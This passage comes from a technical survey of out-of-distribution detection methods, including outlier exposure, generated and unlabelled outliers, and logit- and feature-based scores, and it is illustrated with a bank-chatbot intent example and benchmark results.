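| Penn Treebank, characters | 77.5% | 86.3% | 99.0% | 89.4% |

None of the test outliers came from Wikipedia, so what the networks learned generalized to outliers from other sources. The gains were large, though the baselines were weak by later standards. The character model remained useless at this threshold despite an AUROC of 86%.

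One of the SST classifier's ten outlier sources was IMDB, another collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment. OE raised the AUROC on those reviews from 54.3% to 85.9%. This counts as progress on the benchmark, but the known classes fit these reviews, as they fit the product reviews in the earlier test by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The classifier had learned to reject text from a different source, and someone who wanted to sort film reviews by sentiment would consider many of those rejections false alarms.

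### Which outliers the cues catch

The auxiliary outliers do not have to resemble the ones the detector is later tested on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then exposed it to ordinary web photographs, which raised its AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. The exact source also doesn't seem to matter much. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC for SST from 89.3% to 90.1%.

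The variety of the training outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from ten, thirty and then fifty CIFAR-100 classes, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common outliers are. It rose from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with thirty, but only to 85.3% with fifty. Training on 50,000 auxiliary images worked almost as well as training on a far larger pool. ID images with added noise did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern, and artificial outliers generally worked less well than real ones.

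Detection also depends on how close the auxiliary data is to the ID data. If the auxiliary text differs from the ID text in some trivial way, such as formatting, the model can satisfy the OE objective by detecting that difference. Preprocessing the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text improved detection significantly. But using closer outliers does not always improve detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the most difficult auxiliary images, the detector improved on the hardest outliers and got slightly worse on noise.

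Their full results also include failures that are not visible in the averages. Exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, raising its AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. A classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene improved only from 61.5% to 63.1% when tested on 69 other kinds. The CIFAR-10 classifier did improve against CIFAR-100, from 87.9% to 93.3%, but its auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same web collection that supplied the CIFAR photographs. (Its owners have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.) When Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead, they found only a small gain on that pair. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 test images, OE did worse than no exposure, accepting 84.6% of the test images compared with 80.6%.

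Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, challenge the second premise. They trained an image classifier on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers, and tested it on the remaining classes. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

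This test does show the danger, but it is a severe one for the method. It used only two outlier classes, whereas the gains in the earlier diversity experiment levelled off at thirty. A classifier that only has to tell a keyboard from a porcupine needs to learn very little about either. A bank with thousands of varied failed messages might get better results.

Li and colleagues tested OE with a broader set of auxiliary outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597, a set of natural images, and measured detection on six semantic shifts. OE helped on most of them but not on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They attribute this to how much MNIST differs from natural images. Digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 or the auxiliary photographs, so the network had to extrapolate, and the digits were not easy to detect despite being far from the ID data.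 OE did help with house numbers, which at least appear in photographs. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it cut the share of house numbers accepted from 47.9% to 9.6%.

Li and colleagues also object in principle that a classifier trained with OE still has only ID classes, so its uncertainty is about which class fits, whereas the detector needs to know whether the input came from somewhere else. This objection is strong for an ordinary classifier but weaker for OE, because the ideal MSP after exposure contains $q$, which does measure whether an input came from the ID source or the auxiliary one. In practice, though, the auxiliary source may be the wrong comparison. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural fix for the mismatch, provided its examples represent future outliers, but they doubt that anyone can meet this condition in a setting such as autonomous driving,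 where the unexpected inputs differ each time.

### What happens to the inputs the model was built for

Most of the evidence suggests that OE does little harm to accuracy on ordinary ID data. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers, its error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they trained it with outliers from the beginning, the error fell to 4.26% and detection also improved. Bitterwolf and colleagues found accuracies within about a tenth of a point of the plain classifier's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues did find a marked loss of ID accuracy, but they used a different network and different auxiliary images. The loss therefore looks like a risk of particular set-ups, though no experiment here separates the effect of the network from that of the images.

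More troublingly, Li and colleagues found that OE lowered accuracy by more than ten points under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the source or quality of the images changes. They compared the same two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained normally and one with OE, across three test sets. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain the same kinds of object from other collections, and CIFAR-10-C applies fifteen corruptions such as blur, fog and snow.

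Accuracy measures only whether the highest-scoring class is correct. Lower confidence alone would not change it, so the exposed classifier must have picked the wrong class more often. In the bank example, the same could happen with a customer who types "yo my acct is locked??" If the auxiliary outliers come from internet forums, that message may look more like them than like the tidy training examples, and the model has learned to assign low confidence to such text.

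How much this matters depends on what the system does with unfamiliar inputs. A medical classifier that ought to refuse a scan from an unknown machine may not need to classify it correctly, but a chatbot that passes every informal message to a human is much less useful. The earlier papers did not contradict this finding, because they checked accuracy only on ID test data. The finding comes from one experiment with one small network and one auxiliary set, so the size of the loss elsewhere is unknown. Anyone who trains with OE can measure it by testing the model on a few hundred known requests retyped with errors.

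### Mixing outliers with normal inputs

Researchers have since tried to place the auxiliary outliers where they are most useful. One approach is to blend them with ID data. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) takes an ID image and an outlier, averages their pixels, and averages their targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=\mu\,x_{\text{in}}+(1-\mu)\,x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde{y}=\mu\,y_{\text{in}}+(1-\mu)\,U$$

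With three classes and $\mu$ set to 0.7, an image of the first class gets the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0, 0). Training on many such blends should make confidence fall gradually between the ID data and the outliers, where near outliers are likely to lie.

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the blending to the logits by running the two images through the network separately and mixing the outputs. They also added a consistency penalty, which grows when the logits of a blended image differ from the blend of the two images' logits. They tested the method on images of birds, aircraft and butterflies, holding out some classes as outliers. For auxiliary data, they used about 2.4 million web images, filtered to remove those three subjects.

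Mixing logits alone did worse than ordinary MixOE, with an AUROC of 97.6% against 99.3% on birds at the main setting. The consistency penalty raised both to 99.8% but cut MixOE's accuracy at naming the known birds from 84.9% to 79.6%. On aircraft, the penalty improved both detection and accuracy. So the third premise can fail on one dataset and hold on another with the same method.

Every AUROC in this comparison is above 95%, which leaves little room to rank the variants. Shinohara and colleagues compare versions of MixOE only with each other, not with plain OE or a classifier trained without outliers, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the success on held-out birds came from exposure to outliers.

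### Learning a subspace for each source

A more recent method makes more use of a network's internal features. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced RecOE, which learns two subspaces, or flat slices of the feature space. One captures the main ways in which ID inputs vary and the other does the same for auxiliary outliers. To score an input, RecOE scales its features to a standard length, subtracts the average for the relevant source, and projects the result onto each subspace. The squared distance between the features and their projection is the reconstruction error:

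$$E_j(x)=\lVert \hat z_j-U_jU_j^{\top}\hat z_j\rVert^2,\qquad j\in\{\text{in},\text{aux}\}$$

Here $\hat z_j$ is the adjusted feature vector and the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular directions that span subspace $j$. The OOD score is $E_{\text{in}}-E_{\text{aux}}$, which is high when the outlier subspace describes the input better. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

Suppose there are only three features. The ID subspace is the first axis, the outlier subspace is the second, and both averages are zero.

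| Input | Features | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{aux}}$ | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Like the auxiliary outliers | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Unlike either source | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

An input that resembles neither source gets a middling score, so the detector flags it only if the threshold is low enough. The ID error alone, at 0.82, would have marked it as clearly abnormal.

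Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. One loss reduces the error of ID inputs in the ID subspace and of outliers in the outlier subspace. A second loss penalises any input whose error in the other subspace is below a set margin. A small extra penalty keeps the two subspaces from sharing directions, and ordinary cross-entropy preserves the classes. Without the second loss, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.4% to 29.2%.

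Shen and colleagues report that the complete method accepts fewer outliers than plain OE. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its FPR95 is 4.4%, against 13.8% for OE, and classification accuracy is nearly identical. With ImageNet, the FPR95 figures are 36.3% and 61.9%. They describe the gain as especially large for near outliers, of which RecOE accepts 41.2% and the best competing method accepts 63.3%. However, their near outliers are two collections of scene photographs, which are an easier test than new classes from the same collection as the ID data.

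Transfer was more mixed on the separate ImageNet test sets. The auxiliary images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection related to the ID one. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, RecOE accepted 7.9% of outliers, while Mahalanobis++, a distance-based detector that needs no outliers, accepted 50.2%. On close-up textures, RecOE accepted 55.1% and Mahalanobis++ accepted 5.7%. One would expect this if the auxiliary set contained many plants and animals but few bare surfaces.

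Modelling the outliers' own structure also helps less than the design suggests. A version with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2% on ImageNet, less than two points worse than the full method. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, RecOE had a better FPR95 than OE (63.6% versus 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% versus 85.8%).

RecOE has not yet been given the covariate-shift test that OE failed, since Shen and colleagues measure accuracy only on ordinary ID images. They also note that nobody has established guarantees for outliers unlike the auxiliary ones, and they suggest studying how the auxiliary set's coverage affects detection errors.

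## Replacing collected outliers with generated or unlabelled data

Outlier exposure (OE) needs a varied set of outliers with few normal inputs mixed in. A bank that has just launched its chatbot has no record of failed messages, and Wikipedia sentences may teach the model little about near misses such as "When is my bill due?" The bank could instead generate outliers, learn from unsorted live traffic, or use a few real failures. Many of these methods then train the detector with the OE objective or an extra class, as they would with collected outliers.

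### Rewriting a normal message

The simplest way to generate outliers is to take a message with a known intent and replace the words that express it. Lang and colleagues call this phrase distortion. Some versions mask the words tied to the known classes, and others use a pretrained language model to replace them.

The message "How much do I owe on my water bill?" belongs to the intent "bill balance". A program could blank out "how much" and "owe", leaving "___ do I ___ on my water bill?", and a language model could fill the gaps. The result might be "Where do I sign on my water bill?", which fits none of the ten intents. But it might also be "What do I owe on my water bill?", which still asks for the balance. Training the classifier to be uncertain about that second message would teach it to reject ordinary customers' questions. Lang and colleagues therefore say that distortion produces good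 outliers only with careful filtering.

The information in these outliers comes from the bank's messages and the language model's estimates of what English is plausible. Since each outlier keeps most of its original's wording, they cover near misses far better than they cover unrelated questions, such as those about Peru.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) creates out-of-scope training examples by changing the list of possible intents rather than the message. In its system, a small classifier passes uncertain messages to a large language model along with their most likely intents. To train the large model, the researchers pair each message with a list that omits its true intent and make "out of scope" the right answer. For example, a question about a water bill might come with "PIN change", "account blocked" and "interest rate".

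This needs no filtering as long as none of the listed intents fits. But in use, the list contains the classifier's top predictions, so the list for a question about a due date will probably include "bill balance". The model learns to handle such cases only if its training lists include intents close to the missing one.

### Generated images and generated features

Early work on images used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN to produce images near the edge of the ID data, and trained a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. They tuned the system separately for each source of test outliers.

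Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method with its default settings and a single model for all the test sources. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained classifier on real web images. The false-alarm column gives rates at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images only | 88.1% | 32.3% | 67.2% |
| With GAN images | 89.6% | 37.3% | 69.3% |
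| With GAN images, then real outliers | 97.2% | 11.8% | 77.9% |

The GAN raised AUROC slightly but increased false alarms on CIFAR-10. This result applies to the generators of 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues left text and larger images out of the comparison because that kind of GAN could not generate them reliably.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates outliers as features rather than images. It estimates how each class's features are distributed and samples points from the low-probability edges. Suppose one feature of "PIN change" messages averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. VOS might draw thousands of values from a bell curve with that mean and spread, keep only extreme ones such as 1.6 and 8.3, and use them as outliers. Lang and colleagues report that this proved more tractable than synthesising images, which have many more dimensions.

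VOS relies entirely on the fitted curve to generate outliers. If real PIN requests include unusual but valid ones at 8.3, VOS will train the model to reject them. It also doesn't help if the network places "When is my bill due?" in the middle of the "bill balance" messages, because the sampled outliers all lie at the edges. A later version by Tao and colleagues drops the strong assumption about the curve's shape but still samples around the known classes.

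### Mixing two classes

Another way to generate features is to blend those of two inputs from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mix}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$$

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, gave a geometric reason for treating the blend as an outlier. Late in training, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages end up equally far from a common centre and evenly spread around it. This pattern is called neural collapse. If the averages of $C$ classes lie at distance $m$ from the centre, a blend of two averages lies at distance $r$, where

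$$\frac{r^2}{m^2}=1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\right)$$

With ten classes and an equal blend, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 × 1.11 = 0.44, so the blend is two thirds as far from the centre as the averages are.

BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier until this pattern appears. It then adds a small auxiliary network whose training pulls blended features into shells closer to the centre. A further penalty discourages these features from pointing towards any known class. After training, BootOOD discards the auxiliary network and applies an ordinary OOD score to the classifier.

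The table compares BootOOD's results on near outliers with those of some of the stronger detectors that use no real outliers. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID data | BootOOD | Score BootOOD used | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 31.3% | Length of the feature vector | Distance to nearest neighbours: 90.7%, 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1%, 51.0% | Evenness of the class probabilities | Highest logit: 81.6%, 55.5% |
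| ImageNet-200 | 84.2%, 53.0% | MSP | Classifier trained with logits of fixed norm: 82.4%, 57.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat even the detectors trained on real outliers when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. On CIFAR-10, OE had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve than BootOOD (94.6% against 93.8%).

These gains depend on choosing the right score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, replacing feature length with MSP doubles BootOOD's FPR95 to 62.3%. On CIFAR-100, feature length gives an AUROC of 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. This result is hard to reconcile with BootOOD's mechanism, which is supposed to give outliers shorter features, or with the clear gap in feature length that Wang and colleagues describe on the same dataset. They say they chose each score on ID-only validation data, which cannot directly show which score best separates outliers.

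Blending also assumes that unknown inputs fall between the known classes. But an unknown request such as "Please freeze my account" may fall among messages about blocked accounts. A message that asks to change a PIN and pay a bill may fall between two intents, although the bank can handle both requests.

*DROID* (2025) uses both blended intents and real text from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, as outliers. Its results were steadiest with about 500 outliers of each kind per pass through the training data. The real text makes DROID an outlier-trained detector, and its overall results cannot show how much the blended intents contributed.

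### Asking a language model for outliers

A language model can also write the outliers from scratch. The bank could give it the ten intents and the question "How much do I owe on my water bill?", and ask it for similar messages that no intent covers. It might write "When is my water bill due?", "Why is my bill higher than last month?" and "Can I pay my water bill in two parts?"

Blanking out words would be unlikely to produce all three messages, because the model draws on what it has learned about what customers ask. The bank still has to check the results, since the third message, for instance, might belong to an existing intent for paying bills.

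In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) generated outliers with the language model Llama 3 70B. They put in-distribution examples in the prompt to produce near outliers. For far outliers, they had the model write a few examples, then used those to guide it in writing more. After filtering out repetitive and poor-quality text, they trained a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, to sort inputs into two in-distribution classes and an outlier class.

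One ID dataset contained comments from news sites, labelled toxic or not. The other contained exchanges with a chatbot that were either safe or involved non-violent unethical behaviour such as cheating. The table gives FPR95 for detectors trained with real outliers, generated outliers or no outliers.

| ID data | Test outliers | Real | Generated | None (MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems | 0% | 0% | 100% |
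| News comments | Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 92.3% |
| News comments | Statements about minority groups | 4.8% | 12.7% | 92.8% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6% | 66.4% | 93.4% |

The generated outliers closed much of the gap on the news comments but far less on the chatbot exchanges. Even a model with 8 billion parameters wrote useful outliers, though FPR95 rose from 10.2% to 13.6% on film reviews.

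However, the prompts named the kind of outlier in each test. The prompt for the film-review test specified film reviews. The prompt for the maths test specified word problems with a person, a problem and numbers, and even the answer format of the test collection. So although training used no real outliers, it relied on a description of them. A bank that could describe its future outliers this precisely would have much less need for a general detector.

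An experiment by Abbas and colleagues came closer to testing unknown outliers. They trained a detector on generated maths problems and generated statements about minority groups, then tested it on programming problems, and it accepted none of them. The detector did transfer to a new kind of outlier, but programming problems look very unlike news comments, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle outliers that resemble the comments.

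Generated near outliers can also reduce the original classifier's accuracy. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the ID classes fell from 83.5% without outliers to 68.9% with generated ones and 73.5% with real ones. Abbas and colleagues attribute the drop to how similar the outliers are to the ID text. Keeping the original classifier and training a separate detector avoids this loss, and the separate detector performed about as well on the news comments.

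Some of the remaining errors are arguably correct answers. Abbas and colleagues examined statements about minority groups that the detector had accepted and found that 77 of the 86 it had classed as toxic were in fact toxic.

### Inventing class names

A detector built on CLIP, which matches images to words, needs only the names of possible outliers. Without outlier names, a photograph of a wolf might match "dog" with a probability of 0.9. If a language model adds "wolf" to the list, "dog" might fall to 0.3 and "wolf" might get 0.6. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a quarter of the highest outlier probability from the highest in-distribution probability. For the wolf, this gives 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is low enough to mark the photograph as an outlier. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar idea called ODPC, in which a language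 model generates "peer classes" just outside the known ones for training.

The model's inputs limit the outliers it proposes. Xu and colleagues found that when they gave a model ID photographs as well as class names, it proposed outliers too similar to the photographs, which hurt detection of far outliers. For far outliers, they had the model group the classes into broad categories and suggest a distant label. They then generated an image from that label and showed it to the model before asking for the final name. The builder must choose in advance whether to prepare for near or far outliers, but a deployed system may receive both.

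The benefit on far outliers was also small. Across four ID datasets (birds, cars, food and pets), the average FPR95 was 1.4% with this procedure and 1.7% with names invented from text alone. Scoring each image by its highest match with a known class name, without softmax or invented outliers, gave 1.6%.

### Learning from unsorted traffic

Live traffic contains the outliers that customers actually send, but nobody has separated them from the normal messages. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers, the probability density of the traffic is

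$$p_{\text{traffic}}(x)=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

This mixture is useful if the bank also has a clean set of ID messages. Suppose 1,000 live messages include 800 normal ones and 200 outliers, and two detectors each keep 95% of ID messages. Both accept 760 of the normal ones. If the first detector accepts 840 messages in total, 80 of them are outliers. If the second accepts 770, only 10 are. The bank can count total acceptances without knowing which messages are outliers, and check the 95% requirement on its clean set.

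*Training OOD Detectors in Their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) introduces WOODS, a method based on this principle. It trains a detector to accept as little of the traffic as possible while keeping false alarms and classification errors on the labelled ID data within set limits.

The method assumes that the clean set represents current normal traffic. If customers start writing in slang that is missing from the clean set, the detector can accept fewer messages by rejecting slang, and the false-alarm limit will not prevent this.

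*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du et al., 2024) introduced SAL, short for "separate and learn", which instead picks out likely outliers first. SAL trains a classifier on labelled ID data and computes a gradient for each live message, which measures how the classifier's loss on that message would change as each of its weights changes. Since live messages have no labels, SAL uses the classifier's prediction as the label.

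SAL then subtracts the average ID gradient from each message's gradient and finds the direction in which the differences are largest overall. A message's score is the square of its difference along that direction. For a model with two weights, suppose the average ID gradient is (0.1, 0.1) and the direction is the first axis. A message with gradient (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.8², or 0.64, while one with gradient (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.01. SAL treats messages that score above a threshold as candidate outliers and trains a two-way classifier to distinguish them from the labelled ID messages.

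Du and colleagues proved bounds on the errors of both the filter and the final detector. The bounds require a smooth loss function, enough labelled and unlabelled data, and a classifier that can achieve a low loss on ID data. They also require the traffic's gradients to differ enough from the ID gradients, relative to that loss. This last condition may fail if outliers are rare, or if "When is my bill due?" produces almost the same gradient as a question about the balance. The bounds cover only outliers from the same source as those in the traffic, not a new kind of request that first appears next month.

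### Sorting unlabelled images by meaning

Image benchmarks for semantically coherent OOD detection use the same kind of mixture, with labelled ID images and an unlabelled set that contains both known and unknown classes. Test images are also sorted by content, so a dog from another dataset counts as ID if dogs are a known class. Detectors therefore don't score higher for recognising which dataset an image came from.

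Early methods for this setting cluster all the training images. If one known class dominates a cluster, they give that class's label to the unlabelled images there, and they treat the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that features are poor early in training, so the clusters contain many mistakes, and training on those mistakes makes later clusters worse.

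Their own method sorts the unlabelled images into three groups. It scores each image by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits, which is high when at least one logit is large. On CIFAR-10, it compares this score with those of the labelled images after 30 passes through the data. It adds images that score above 90% of the labelled images to the ID data, treats those below the 30th percentile as outliers, and leaves out the rest.

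The table gives averages over six test sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as the unlabelled data.

| Use of the unlabelled images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 46.0% |
| Treat them all as outliers (OE) | 88.9% | 50.5% |
| Filter by clustering (UDG) | 93.8% | 36.2% |
| Filter by clustering with energy scores (ET-OOD) | 96.3% | 22.8% |
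| Sort into three groups | 97.5% | 13.1% |

Treating every unlabelled image as an outlier did worse than ignoring them all, though the two results come from separate comparisons and the training may have differed. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the three-way method still had the best AUROC and FPR95, but it accepted 60.4% of outliers.

The results depend heavily on the thresholds. One poor pair reduced the AUROC to 73.5%, far below the result with no unlabelled data. Peng and colleagues used the best pair of those they tried on this benchmark, which a builder without test outliers might not find. They set the outlier threshold to put 30% of the labelled ID images below it, so a collection of mostly normal images could fill the outlier group with them. Tiny ImageNet also supplied one of the six test sets.

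### Adding outliers as they arrive

Someone building a detector may have too few real outliers for ordinary outlier exposure (OE). Lang and colleagues describe two ways to extend a small set. Chen and Yu (2021) used known outliers to find candidates in another dataset and kept the most useful ones. Zeng and colleagues (2021) added deliberately difficult noise to internal features to create more varied examples.

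AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' detector for summarisation and translation models, can start with no outliers and use them as they become available. It works on the features that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors often average these features over the whole text, which can hide an anomaly. For example, a normal text whose two tokens have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average, (0, 0), as an outlier whose tokens have features (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

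AP-OOD learns directions in the feature space and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. With the direction (1, 1), the normal text's first token gets about 98% of the weight, which moves the weighted average to about (0.96, 0.96). The outlier's tokens get equal weight, so its average stays at (0, 0). AP-OOD measures how far each weighted average lies along the direction, which is about 1.9 for the normal text and 0 for the outlier. It then subtracts the value for the training texts as a whole and squares the result, which gives about 0 for the normal text and 3.7 for the outlier. The full detector sums these squared differences over many directions.

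Without outliers, training makes the distance $d^2$ small for ID texts, while a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. When auxiliary outliers are available, AP-OOD adds a loss for each of them, multiplied by a chosen weight:

$$-\log\left(1-e^{-d^2}\right)$$

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, while one at 3.7 has a loss of 0.025. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that still look normal.

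Hofmann and colleagues tested the version without outliers on a summariser trained on BBC news and on an English-to-French translator. They took features from either the input text or the model's output. The table gives average FPR95.

| Task | Features | AP-OOD | Best other detector tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Input | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Summarisation | Output | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Translation | Input | 75.3% | 80.3% |
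| Translation | Output | 70.4% | 77.1% |

In summarisation, FPR95 fell from 74.2% to 12.9% using input features on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which resemble BBC news more than forum posts do. In translation, AP-OOD did better than its rivals but still accepted most outliers, including about 94% of one set of news sentences when it used output features. Some of these may be poor examples of outliers, since a general translation model may have been trained on similar text.

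For summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues then added up to 10,000 auxiliary outliers from C4, a large collection of web pages. AUROC rose as they added more, and AP-OOD beat the three other detectors they tested at every number of outliers they tried. They caution that the boundary can end up in the wrong place if the auxiliary outliers differ from those that occur in use.

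## Detecting outliers from in-distribution labels alone

A bank that has labeled its messages with ten intents but has no collected or generated outliers can still get an OOD score from its intent classifier. It rarely has to retrain the classifier, because most label-only scores are computed from the classifier's logits or internal features.

### Scores from the logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits. Two popular alternatives also use their overall level. One is the maximum logit, and the other is energy, which adds up the exponentials of all the logits. Written so that a higher score means a more unusual input, they are

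$$S_{\text{max logit}}(x)=-\max_k z_k,\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{k}e^{z_k}$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The MSP is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.936, and the energy is −ln 58.3, or −4.07. Adding six to every logit multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, so the MSP stays at 0.936 while the energy falls to −10.07.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
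|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | −4 | −4.07 |
| 10, 7, 6 | 0.936 | −10 | −10.07 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.333 | −4 | −5.10 |

The last row might belong to a vague banking message such as "I need help with my account". It is the most suspicious of the three by MSP, because the classifier splits its probability between intents. But it is more normal than the first message by energy, because three logits of 4 add up to more support than one.

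A weakness of energy is that ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the logits, which is the information energy adds to MSP. Training minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged.

The level is often informative anyway. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 70.7% for MSP, 65.0% for maximum logit and 64.8% for energy with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. But the advantage does not hold for every network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five outlier sets, and energy did no better than MSP on average (53.0% against 52.7%), while maximum logit reached 49.0%. On one ResNet-50, energy accepted 95.9% of outliers and MSP accepted 72.0%.

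The failure may come from how that network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on the same images with different recipes. Some modern recipes blend pairs of training images to raise accuracy, but they also narrow the range of the maximum logits, so the values for ID images and outliers overlap more. The ResNet-50 on which energy failed has an accuracy of 80.9%, well above the 76.2% of the original recipe, so its training probably included similar techniques.

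### Scores from the features

The second family of scores uses the features $\phi(x)$ from just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average $\mu_c$ of each class's training features, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around their class averages. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that spread:

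$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The nearest-neighbour score is simpler. It is the distance from $\phi(x)$ to the $k$-th closest training example, $\phi_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{(k)}\rVert$$

Suppose a classifier has only two features. Four "account blocked" messages lie at (1, 2), (5, 2), (3, 1.5) and (3, 2.5), and four "PIN change" messages form the same pattern eight units to the right. The class averages are (3, 2) and (11, 2). Within each class, the variance is 2 along the first feature and 0.125 along the second.

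| New message | Distance to nearest training message | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 1 | 3² / 2 = 4.5 |
| (3, 3.5) | 1 | 1.5² / 0.125 = 18 |

With $k$ set to 1, the two messages have equal nearest-neighbour scores. The Mahalanobis score is four times as high for the second message, because known messages vary a lot along the first feature and very little along the second. Accounting for this difference in variation helps if each intent forms a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires training examples near every kind of normal message.

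The nearest-neighbour detector is classified as label-only here because its features come from a network trained with class labels. The formula itself uses no labels, so the detector would be label-free if the features came from a network trained without them.

Müller and Hein found that real features often violate the Mahalanobis assumptions badly. Some classes have much longer feature vectors than others, and some spread more widely. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 along some direction and an equally large class has a variance of 9. The shared variance is 5, so an input three units from the centre of the tighter class should score 9 but scores only 1.8. In several networks, outliers with short feature vectors, including plain black images, got low scores and passed as normal.

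The remedy, Mahalanobis++, first divides each feature vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Across the 44 classifiers, this cut the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours. On one network, the original detector accepted at least a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic noise, while Mahalanobis++ did so in none. Normalisation did not help three of the classifiers, two of which were trained with a method that already controls feature lengths.

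### Making the known classes tighter

A builder who can retrain the classifier can also reshape its features. Supervised contrastive training pulls together the features of messages with the same intent and pushes apart those with different intents. Two differently worded "PIN change" messages should end up close together and far from any message about a blocked account. Lang and colleagues report that researchers applied this to text hoping that unknown messages would fall in the gaps between intents. Lu and colleagues describe CIDER, an image method that uses one loss to make each class compact and another to maximise the angles between the classes' central directions.

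The choice of score matters even more after training with a supervised contrastive loss. Müller and Hein's collection includes a ResNet-50 trained this way. Nearest neighbours accepted 47.0% of outliers with that network, compared with 67.8% with the other ResNet-50. Plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% with the contrastive network, compared with 49.5% with the other, but Mahalanobis++ accepted only 44.5% with the contrastive network. The two networks may differ in other ways, so the contrastive loss may not explain the whole change.

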